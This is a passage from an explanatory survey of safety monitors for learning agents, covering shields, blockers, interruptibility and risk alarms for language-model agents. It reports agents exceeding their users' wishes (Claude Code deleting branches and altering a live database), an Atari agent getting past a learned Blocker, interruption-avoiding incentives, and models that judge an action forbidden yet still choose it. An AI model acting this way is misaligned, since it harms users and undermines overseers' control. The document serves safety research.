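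Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of measuring danger for a simulated robot that had to reach a target among pillars:

- a critic trained on a policy that moved at random;
- the distance to the nearest pillar, which the robot would not normally know;
- a critic trained on a recovery policy while that policy learned to avoid collisions.

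Using the random-policy critic led to the most reward and the fewest violations. Distance came next, and the recovery policy's own critic came last on both measures. On maps of the scores, the random-policy critic's score fell evenly in all directions around each pillar, while the recovery policy's critic was patchy, which may explain the difference. A policy that is good at avoiding pillars probably provides few examples of failure, and it may be safe in places where another policy would crash. Wang and colleagues think that distance did worse than the random-policy critic because it doesn't depend on the robot's action. A robot close to a pillar is in much less danger when it is moving away.

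Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the warning from Srinivasan and colleagues about reckless data. A robot in an open room loses little by keeping well away from pillars. On a narrow bridge, a critic that estimates danger as if every future step were random might rule out crossing altogether. Wang and colleagues tested a single environment with five runs per method, so random data may not be best in general.

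A more recent method avoids tying the estimate to an old policy. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action, on demonstrations of successes and failures. Before the robot moves, the world model simulates the next few steps, with the current task policy choosing the actions, and adds up the discounted chances of failure. When the task policy changes, the simulated steps change too, even though the world model stays fixed. The critic again looks only a limited number of steps ahead, which Li and colleagues found sufficient for handling objects.

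They tested it on a real robot arm that pushed fragile objects, avoided a moving obstacle and played a simple form of soccer within a boundary. Failures that needed a person to step in, such as broken objects, fell by 73.1% on average while the robot was learning, and task performance rose by 11.3%. A recovery policy trained on demonstrations took over when the predicted risk was too high, so the improvement can't be credited to the risk prediction alone. The world model can be wrong about situations the demonstrations did not cover.

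### Keeping rare failures in the data

Failures are scarce even when designers try to produce them. For the block-lifting task in *Recovery RL*, the researchers added noise to the arm's movements near the blocks to make toppling more likely, but only 363 of 20,000 recorded steps contained a violation. The method did much worse without pre-training on such data. It did well with just 1,000 recorded steps, which would contain about 18 violations at the same rate, but did worse with fewer.

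*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) fills a fixed share of every training batch with unsafe steps, as intrinsic fear does, so that its critic doesn't forget failures as they become rarer.

Their critic for a simulated four-legged robot also goes back to a fixed window, predicting whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps. It gives less weight to failures near the end of the window, where the link between a state and the fall is less certain. An extra training term keeps the safety scores consistent over time by discouraging sharp drops along safe stretches and sharp rises before a fall. The critic therefore learns from both direct labels and the order of events.

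In tests run entirely in simulation, Ju and colleagues found that a window of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best when the robot met rougher ground and stronger pushes than in training. A window of 50 steps should give more warning, but the critic was harder to train and too cautious in new conditions, which lowered rewards and sometimes success. With the shorter window, their full system, which also corrects the robot's actions, succeeded more often than a standard controller and one with a safety filter that looks one step ahead.

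*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) shows that pre-training can still matter a lot. Its critic scores options, which are actions that last for several steps, in a driving task where the agent must avoid a military zone and, during school hours, the streets around a school. On a large map, an agent with a pre-trained critic had almost no violations. An agent whose critic had to learn during the task still had 87% and 83% fewer violations than the two baselines that reliably solved the task. These figures are averages over ten training runs.

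### Scores for unfamiliar states

A neural network gives a score for any input, including states unlike anything in its training data. Several recent methods train a group of critics from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a state is unfamiliar. These methods differ in how they combine the critics' scores. Suppose five critics rate an action at 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.3. A method that averages the scores would allow the action, because the average is 0.20.

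*Don't Trade Off Safety* uses an upper confidence bound, which is the average plus a margin that grows as the critics disagree more. With a margin of one standard deviation, the score is 0.40. Ju and colleagues average only the most pessimistic critics, and the two highest scores here average 0.375. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the worst estimate from its four critics, so one low estimate isn't enough for an action to count as safe. That rule gives 0.60 in the example. All three rules would stop the action, but using the worst estimate is the most sensitive to one faulty critic.

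A group of critics can still be wrong together, because they usually learn from the same data. In Ju and colleagues' system, disagreement among the critics lowers the estimate of safety, which makes an intervention more likely, but it also loosens the safety constraint, which makes the correction to the robot's action smaller. The designers wanted to avoid forceful corrections based on an unreliable critic, so the robot may get only a weak correction when an unfamiliar situation is dangerous.

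Overestimating harm everywhere can make an agent useless, so *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated harm only for unsafe or unfamiliar combinations of state and action. The average estimate for these combinations must reach a set minimum, while estimates for all others follow the ordinary Bellman equation. The method learns only from recorded data, so the agent can't test whether an unfamiliar action is harmless.

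### Turning scores into probabilities

Designers cannot treat a pessimistic, discounted score as a probability when they weigh harm against lost reward. By the smoke detector rule, the delivery robot should take its detour when the chance of a fall exceeds 0.5%. But at a discount of 0.9, a certain fall 51 steps away scores less than 0.5%. *EigenSafe* (2025) objects more generally that the outputs of many learned critics need not match the actual chance of staying safe. It argues for critics that track this probability over long periods, so that designers can trade safety against performance precisely and avoid needless caution.

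Discounting can also make an agent too cautious if the critic predicts success instead of failure. At a discount of 0.95, an agent that is certain to reach its goal safely in 20 steps gets a score of only 0.36. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a factor that compensates for the discount. When the estimates were compared with the true probability of reaching the goal while avoiding danger, those made with the factor were significantly less conservative.

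## Blocking or replacing dangerous actions

A danger critic's score has no effect until another component acts on it. A shield removes or replaces an unsafe action before the agent carries it out, whereas a penalty works slowly because the agent has to learn from it. Like Simon's interrupts, a shield suits cases in which a slower process, here learning, would finish too late.

### Working out which states are safe

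In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training starts. Designers first write a safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. The operator G means "always", so G(level < 100) requires that a water tank always hold less than 100 litres. A rule can also cover durations, such as requiring a valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

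The designers also supply an abstract model, which lists what could happen after each action and omits whatever doesn't matter for the rule. For the tank, they only need to know that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litres flow out. They don't need to know the heater's energy use, which the agent is learning to reduce.

A small grid shows how the computation works. Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time here:

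| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| Bottom row | floor | ice | ice | hole |

The robot goes where it steers on the floor, but on ice it may slide one cell to the right instead. The rule is G(not in the hole), meaning that the robot must never be in the hole.

The algorithm starts with the seven cells outside the hole and removes any cell where no action is certain to keep the robot in the remaining cells. It first removes the ice in column 3, because the robot could slide into the hole whatever it did. It then removes the ice in column 2, because the robot could slide to column 3. Each of the five floor cells has at least one safe move, so the algorithm stops. These cells form the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

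The shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region. When the robot is in column 2 of the top row, the shield blocks the step down, even though the robot would still be two slides from the hole. In the tank, the shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could bring the level too close to 100.

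This guarantee holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm, provided the robot starts in the winning region and the real environment never does anything the model rules out. In the tank example, once an observation contradicts the model, the published shield permits every action from then on. A leak that drained the tank faster than 1 litre per second could switch off the protection, so designers would need a separate alarm for such contradictions.

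### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen. Replacement works even with a policy that no longer learns. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested both arrangements. They computed the shields for two grid worlds, of 81 and 135 cells, in two seconds or less. The shielded agents broke no rules and tended to learn faster than the unshielded ones. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing how well the agent played. That shield read the depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, whereas the agent saw only the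 screen. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on gauges, which can be wrong.

### Accepting a small risk

A strict shield keeps the robot off the ice even if the robot would rarely slide there. Probabilistic shields, which Nils Jansen and colleagues described in 2020, calculate the chance that the agent will break the rule if it takes a given action and then behaves as safely as possible. They block the action if that chance is too high.

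Suppose the robot slides on 10% of its steps on ice. In column 3, its safest action is to step up, which carries a 10% risk of falling. In column 2, it would have to slide twice in a row to fall, so the risk is 1%. With a risk threshold of 5%, the shield lets the robot step onto the ice in column 2 but not in column 3. If the robot slides into column 3, the risk of every action exceeds the threshold, and the shield needs a fallback, such as choosing the least risky action.

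The threshold limits the risk of each decision, but the risk still adds up over a run. A robot that crosses the ice in column 2 a hundred times has a 63% chance of falling at least once. To limit the total risk, designers would have to give the robot a risk budget for the whole run and subtract the risk of each crossing from it.

The result also depends on the probabilities in the model. If the robot really slides on 30% of its steps, three times the rate in the model, the risk in column 2 is 9%, nine times the calculated 1%, and the shield should have blocked the step.

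*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of this work for grid worlds. One function call turns the grid into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities, and the shield is ready before training begins. The grids include a slippery cliff above lava and a pursuer that tries to catch the agent. The shield is built for the pursuer's worst possible behaviour, so the agent can focus on learning its task. The automation works because a grid world is already a program with known rules, whereas in a real warehouse somebody would still have to measure how often the robot slips.

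Calculating every risk in advance can take a lot of time and memory. The method in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates risks while the agent runs, for the states it could reach soon.

### Learning when to hand over control

Recovery RL replaces the model with examples of failure. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly placed the agent at a random point and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The danger critic and the recovery policy both trained on these recordings before the task policy took its first step. At each step of the actual task, the system then does the following:

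1. The task policy, which learns only from the task's reward, proposes an action.
2. The critic scores that action.
3. If the score is at or below the threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses one that should lower the risk.
4. The system stores the result for both policies and the critic to learn from.

After a takeover, the fourth operation has to record different actions for different parts of the system. Suppose the task policy proposes moving right, towards an obstacle, and the recovery policy moves the arm left. The system records "left" for the critic and the recovery policy, because they have to learn what each movement does. For the task policy, it records "right" together with the result of moving left. The task policy can then learn that proposing "right" there doesn't bring it closer to the goal. Without this relabelling, the task policy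 rarely completed the block-lifting task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. One is a network that outputs an action directly. The other uses a learned model to simulate several steps ahead and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk. Both did well at navigation, but the second was much better at lifting a block without toppling others, perhaps because planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

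The researchers compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. They added 1 to the numbers of successes and violations, then divided successes by violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next-best method. This ratio is very sensitive when violations are rare. With 100 successes, a single violation cuts it from 101 to 50.5. Recovery RL was still among the safest methods on every task, and its success rate at least matched the next-best method's on every task except block lifting with a second moving arm.

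On the real surgical robot, the arm had to come within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Recovery RL did about three times as well on the same measure, but the test had only three runs per method and compared it only with an unconstrained algorithm and one with an automatically adjusted penalty.

### A blocker trained on human interventions

A person can also decide what to block, so the designers don't have to define danger in advance. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play slowed-down Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every catastrophic action. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and it took over for the rest of training. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

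The researchers chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each. The agents with a Blocker still played well. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

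Road Runner was harder. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but a player who dies at the right moment can repeat part of that level and collect more points than on the unfamiliar second one. An early Blocker stopped the agent from dying in the usual way. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to move along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for its pursuer. The Blocker did not classify this position as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent.

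Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without supervision. The result also shows that a Blocker's accuracy on old data is a poor guide to its reliability once an agent has millions of attempts and a reason to get past it.

The researchers also tested the penalty without the block, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action at a dangerous moment still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent stopped choosing such actions only when the researchers turned off its learning and made it always take its most likely action, which suggests that forgetting was the cause. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs the Blocker permanently.

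Human time is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. The researchers estimate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). A more careful agent would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would then take 110 days. People also can't intervene in tasks that move faster than they can react.

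### Two driving policies and a fear-based limit

Rong and colleagues' driving system, Brain-SAD, combines a fear penalty in routine driving with a takeover in emergencies. As in SAGE, the fear signal is a weighted sum of predicted collision risk and uncertainty, but Brain-SAD computes it over several simulated steps. The signal feeds two running totals that represent nervousness and calmness, which the researchers name after brain chemicals. Each total keeps part of its previous value, and nervousness grows with fear while calmness grows with 1 minus fear. An emergency policy takes over from the routine one whenever nervousness exceeds calmness.

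Keeping part of the old values stops the car from switching back and forth whenever fear changes briefly, but it also delays the alarm. Suppose each total keeps 80% of its old value and adds 20% of the new one, and the two totals have equal weight. If fear has long been 0.1 and jumps to 0.9, nervousness overtakes calmness on the fourth step, about 0.4 seconds later in this simulation. Brain-SAD learns the actual percentages from experience.

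To limit the emergency policy's actions, the system looks for nearby vehicles on course for a collision and calculates how hard the car must brake for each one:

braking needed = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × (distance − minimum gap))

For a car 25 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second, with a minimum gap of 5 metres, the required braking is 2.5 metres per second squared. The system then takes the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, braking at least as hard as the most urgent vehicle requires. Later, the emergency policy learns to imitate these corrected actions.

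The table shows results at a simulated intersection where one vehicle turns in suddenly from the side, averaged over three rounds of 150 runs.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 97.6% | 22.3 s |
| Routine policy only | 97.3% | 29.8 s |
| Routine policy only, without the fear penalty | 93.6% | 29.8 s |
| Emergency policy only | 93.3% | 23.3 s |
| Emergency policy only, without the braking requirement | 92.0% | 24.2 s |
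| Emergency policy only, without any action limits | 82.0% | 26.4 s |

Switching between the policies made the car much faster but hardly safer than the routine policy alone. The fear penalty prevented more collisions than the braking requirement did. The large drop in the last row comes from also removing a fixed limit on steering and acceleration, which is unrelated to fear.

At a busier intersection, Brain-SAD succeeded on 97.1% of runs, slightly more than the best competitor, SafeAuto, at 96.7%. FNI-RL, the earlier fear-based method, succeeded on 93.5%. Brain-SAD also drove closer to other vehicles, with a median time to collision of 1.1 seconds, shorter than for 12 of its 14 competitors. Because its predictions and its switch are learned, Brain-SAD has no guarantee like that of a strict shield.

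### What an agent learns from being overridden

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to assign reward when a shield replaces an unsafe action the agent has chosen. If the agent receives the reward for the replacement action, it isn't penalized for the unsafe choice, and its final policy may still propose many unsafe actions. If it receives a penalty instead, it learns to propose fewer of them but is not guaranteed to stop. The shield therefore has to stay on in both cases. In the larger grid world, penalties also led to a worse route, and only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path.

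Overriding an agent's actions can also trap it in a loop. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a robot with an obstacle between it and its target could shuttle back and forth, even after training had finished. The task policy drove it forward until the alarm sounded, then the recovery policy drove it back until the alarm stopped. To address this, the researchers gave the task policy a bonus in risky states for proposing actions similar to those of the recovery policy.

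They then switched off the takeovers to see what the task policies had learned. A policy trained without any protection had an average violation score of 15.8. Training with takeovers lowered the score to 8.0, and adding the two versions of the bonus lowered it further to 5.8 and 4.3. All four policies earned similar rewards. Training with takeovers therefore made the policy safer on its own, but not safe enough to do without them. In a separate test, training with the bonus but no takeovers made the robot safer than an unprotected one, but it still needed takeovers to stay safe throughout.

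An agent that learns to expect interruptions may avoid useful work or try to prevent them, so designers sometimes don't want it to learn from interruptions at all. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions. The paper's example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch more valuable ones from outside, where a person has to stop it and carry it in whenever it rains.

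Suppose sorting is worth 6 points and fetching 10, and the person interrupts half of the trips, which then earn nothing. Q-learning and a related algorithm, Sarsa, reach different conclusions:

- Q-learning values going outside by the best action available there. Fetching is still worth 10 points whenever the robot gets to do it, so the robot goes out.
- Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually carries out next. Half of the time this is fetching, worth 10, and half of the time it is the forced return, worth 0. Going out is then worth only 5, so the robot stays indoors.

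Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action that the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the one imposed by the interruption. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states and enough uninterrupted steps for the robot to keep trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that an idealised agent can be safely interruptible in a much wider range of environments.

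The result depends on recording the action that the robot carried out. When training the task policy, Recovery RL instead records the action that the policy proposed, so even Q-learning would learn which proposals lead to a takeover. A penalty for each interruption has a similar effect. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward, so the robot can learn even when the person's corrections are far from perfect.

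Designers therefore have to choose between making an agent safely interruptible and penalizing it for each alarm. A safely interruptible agent has no reason to resist its shield, but it will keep entering situations that trigger it. Penalizing alarms gives the agent a reason to stay away from danger, but also a reason to find dangers that the alarm misses, as in Road Runner.

### Shields that learn what to block

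Several methods reduce the need for a ready-made model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes one that builds an approximate model from the agent's training experience and computes a shield from it. Such a shield can't block a danger that this experience has not yet revealed, so safety is no longer guaranteed from the first step of training.

Two of the 2026 methods described earlier, *RECREG* and the system by Ju and colleagues, also learn when to step in. In most robot systems that learn from human takeovers, a person has to watch, choose when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these tasks, along with returning control, to a second agent that learns alongside the first. A person stays as a backup because the second agent can make mistakes while it is learning.

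### How blocking compares with a penalty

| Mechanism | Guarantee | What people must supply | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear penalty | None during training | Recognition of catastrophes after they happen | Training a fear model |
| Strict shield | No violations, if the model covers everything that can happen | A rule, a model and reliable sensors | Solving the game in advance |
| Probabilistic shield | Limited risk per decision, if the probabilities are right | The same, plus probabilities | Calculating the risk of each action |
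| Recovery RL | None in practice | Recorded examples of failure | Training a critic and a second policy |
| Human-trained blocker | None | Hours or months of supervision | Training a classifier |

Strict shields provide the strongest protection, but they are hard to scale because the algorithm has to consider every combination of the rule's states and the model's states. The water tank has only 602 combinations. A warehouse with five moving vehicles, each in one of 100 cells, has 10 billion combinations of positions, even before counting the rule's states. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out detail. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues limited the car's shield to data on which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. A coarser model that still covers every possibility makes the shield block some safe actions.

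A fear penalty avoids this calculation and can work directly from camera images. Designers can also combine it with a small shield that blocks the few actions they know to be catastrophic, such as driving off a loading dock, while the penalty discourages dangers that nobody has modelled.

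## Risk alarms for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, a neural network that generates text, to choose the steps towards a goal a user has described. The program carries out each step as a tool call, such as a command to send an email or delete a file, and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing the next step.

A language-model agent's state is everything it has read and done so far, so an alarm has no physical position to measure, such as distance from a ledge. The same action can also be routine or disastrous depending on what the user asked for. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature in the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, lists several real incidents. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another,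 it tried to alter a live database. Both commands would have been acceptable if the user had wanted them. A detector for these agents therefore has to compare actions with things people express in words, such as a request, a rule or a description of past harm.

### An agent that calls for its own checks

Checking every step thoroughly takes time. One existing guard made tasks take almost five times as long, as Yu, Yang and colleagues found in *Spider-Sense* (2026). Their own system lets the agent decide when to call for a check:

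1. Standing instructions tell the agent to look for risk in four kinds of text: the user's request, its own plan, the action it is about to take and the result of a tool call.
2. If something looks suspicious, the agent pauses and puts the text between special tags, which send it to an inspector for that kind of text.
3. The inspector turns the text into a list of numbers and measures how similar it is to stored descriptions of known attacks. If there is a close match, the inspector returns a warning at once.
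4. If there is no close match, a language model compares the text with the most similar stored cases and writes a verdict with reasons.
5. The agent reads the result and accepts the text, rejects it or removes the suspicious part.

In one published log, an agent was about to upload system logs to cloud storage. The closest stored pattern had a similarity of only 0.46, so the system passed the text to the language model, which classified the upload as a probable data leak. The agent then asked the user for details of the destination.

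Yu and colleagues tested the system on attacks at all four stages and on 153 harmless tasks that looked like attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max alone | 45.5% | 35.3% | 21.6 s |
| Qwen-max with Spider-Sense | 13.6% | 10.4% | 23.4 s |
| Claude 3.5 alone | 35.2% | 51.4% | 30.5 s |
| Claude 3.5 with Spider-Sense | 9.5% | 19.1% | 41.7 s |

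The false-alarm rate should be lower in ordinary work, where fewer tasks resemble attacks. The paper's headline delay of 8.3% applies only to Qwen-max, and the delay with Claude 3.5 was 37%.

The inspector can correct a false alarm, but it never examines a danger the agent did not detect. Removing the agent's sensing of risk in its own proposed actions raised the attack success rate by 29.9 percentage points. The agent also makes the final decision, so it can overrule a correct warning.

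### Predicting the chance of an unsafe state

Some hazards arise from a series of harmless steps. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that puts water on to boil and then leaves to fetch a parcel. The safety rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that detects only violations would not sound an alarm until the ten minutes were up.

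ProbGuard predicts the violation from a simplified model of the agent's behaviour. Designers write yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state. The system counts how often each state followed each other state in 30 recorded runs of a task. In the stove example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" 31 times out of 184, which gives that change a probability of about 17%. The system also adds one imaginary observation of every physically possible change, so that changes absent from the recordings aren't treated as impossible.

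While the agent works, the monitor answers the same questions about the current situation and calculates the chance that the run will never reach an unsafe state. Suppose the agent has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step it has a 60% chance of switching the stove off, a 10% chance of exceeding the time limit and a 30% chance of doing neither. If switching the stove off ends the danger, the chance of staying safe is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86. This is below a threshold of 0.9, so the alarm would sound. The figure estimates an actual probability, unlike a danger critic's discounted score, so designers can compare it directly with the risk they are willing to accept.

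After an alarm, ProbGuard can halt the agent, or it can add a message to the agent's prompt giving the rule, the current state and the predicted risk, and let the agent reconsider. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared these responses on simulated household tasks, using an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
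| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe runs by 38 percentage points and completed tasks by 49 points, so it probably stopped more harmless runs than harmful ones. The warning preserved most of the agent's usefulness but left more than five times as many unsafe runs as the halting rule. Both used the same detector and threshold, so the difference comes from what happened after the alarm.

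Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor in a driving simulator, where the controller was not a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs. Its average warning time before a violation ranged across seven scenarios from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 15.84 seconds. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest average was 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was 100%.

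The monitor adds about 100 milliseconds per decision in driving and less than 50 milliseconds in the household tasks, where it calculates the probabilities for all states in advance. The accuracy of its predictions depends on its questions and recordings. If no question covers whether the pot contains oil or water, the model treats both situations as the same. Thirty runs are also too few to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the household predictions are within 10 percentage points of the truth. That would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task.

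### Tracking risk as it builds up

Writing yes-or-no questions is harder for an office agent that may handle any kind of file or message. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. The paper's system learns its own summary of a run instead of relying on questions from designers.

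Before each action, DreamGuard reads the task, the latest observation and the proposed action. A language model turns each into 2,560 numbers. A smaller network combines these numbers with its hidden state, a fixed-size summary of the run so far, and predicts what the hidden state will be if the action goes ahead. It uses this prediction to compute two scores, one for immediate hazard and one for accumulated risk.

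The network first learns to predict what an agent will observe next, then trains on runs with each hazardous step labeled. The target for the accumulated-risk score is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before the hazard, and 0.26 three steps before. This resembles intrinsic fear with a fear radius of 3, except that the targets decrease with distance from the hazard.

DreamGuard smooths the accumulated-risk score in two ways, with a running average over the whole run and an average over the last few steps. It then combines both averages with the immediate score so that several weak signs can add up to a strong one. If the three values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 and all have full weight, the combined score is

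1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.76

The output is one of three decisions. BLOCK means that the immediate score alone has crossed its threshold, and HOLD means that the combined score has crossed a different one. Both stop the action before it takes effect. PASS lets the action run.

To set a threshold, the system records the highest score in each safe run. With 99 safe runs and a false-alarm target of 10%, the threshold would be the 90th-lowest of these scores. About one in ten new safe runs would then raise an alarm, provided they resembled the old ones.

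Lin and colleagues trained the system and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. They then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, which mostly contain immediate hazards.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms on safe runs | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 3.63 steps |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.33 steps |
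| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 0.27 steps |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.61 steps |

The SafetyDrift percentages match 26 detections in 27 unsafe runs and one false alarm in 27 safe runs, so they are less precise than they look. The rise in false alarms on the other benchmarks suggests that designers should reset the thresholds for each new kind of work. Lead times were also much shorter on those benchmarks. On ASSE-Security, the first alarm came before the hazardous step in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. An alarm at the hazardous step is still in time because DreamGuard scores an action before it runs. However, the detection rate also counts alarms that come after that step.

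Each DreamGuard check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for guards that use a language model to reason about every step. In a live test, an agent running on GPT-5.1 stayed safe on 9 of 48 unsafe tasks without a guard and on 35 with DreamGuard. It completed 49 of 52 harmless tasks without the guard and 47 with it.

### Judging an action unsafe and still preferring it

DreamGuard can itself stop an action, whereas Spider-Sense and ProbGuard's prompt warnings rely on the agent to act on what it learns. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's safety judgement controls its choice of action. They described office tasks to three openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. In these tasks, the rules forbade an action that was technically possible.

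Each model faced the same situation in two forms. In one, it had to answer ALLOW or BLOCK for the forbidden action. In the other, it had to choose the next tool call. Out of 60 test cases, Qwen answered BLOCK but still gave the forbidden call a higher probability than the alternatives in 16. Mistral did so in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

A model might do this because the information about danger has faded by the time it chooses an action. To check, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise forbidden actions from activations recorded while a model was making a judgement. They then applied the classifier, unchanged, to activations recorded while the model was choosing an action. At the best layer of each network, the classifier ranked a random pair of forbidden and permitted cases correctly 87.5% of the time for Qwen, 84.0% for Gemma and 75.6% for Mistral, compared with 50% for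 guessing. Most of the information was therefore still present when the models chose an action.

The researchers next used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations to see how its behaviour changes. Steering also works with directions linked to emotions. In this experiment, one direction reliably pushed the judgement towards BLOCK. When they added it while the model was choosing an action, it changed the preference far less than a direction derived from the action choice itself: only 2.1% as much in Qwen, 3.6% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral. In Gemma, this small change even favoured the forbidden action.

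Chen and colleagues conclude that judgement and action depend on largely separate internal controls, so a model can represent a danger without that representation controlling its behaviour. Training a model to recognise danger better may therefore do little to improve how it behaves. Written verdicts had more influence on the models' choices. When the researchers put "BLOCK" rather than "ALLOW" into the prompt just before the choice, all three models shifted strongly away from the forbidden action. This may explain why ProbGuard's written warnings helped, although they did not prevent every unsafe run.

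The experiment measured preferences between possible tool calls, not completed tasks, so 16 out of 60 isn't an accident rate. A similar gap appears when agents actually make the calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of the time in simulated workplaces and found that all six sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety.

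Cartagena and Teixeira also compared a monitor that only logged forbidden calls with one that blocked them. The agents attempted such calls at the same rate in both conditions, but blocking reduced leaks of personal information. A monitor that only logs calls can detect them but not stop them, so it fails Simon's requirement that an interrupt be able to set aside the current program.

### An alarm with the authority to block

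Claude Code, the coding agent whose incidents Anthropic described, now has an alarm of this kind. In its auto mode, low-risk actions such as reading files run without review, and a separate language model checks the rest before they run. This classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a bad action.

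A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action and decides whether to block it. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It also raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

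At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, an agent that made 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Ending the session at every alarm would therefore make long tasks impractical. Instead, the system tells the agent that the call was refused and instructs it to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person to take over.

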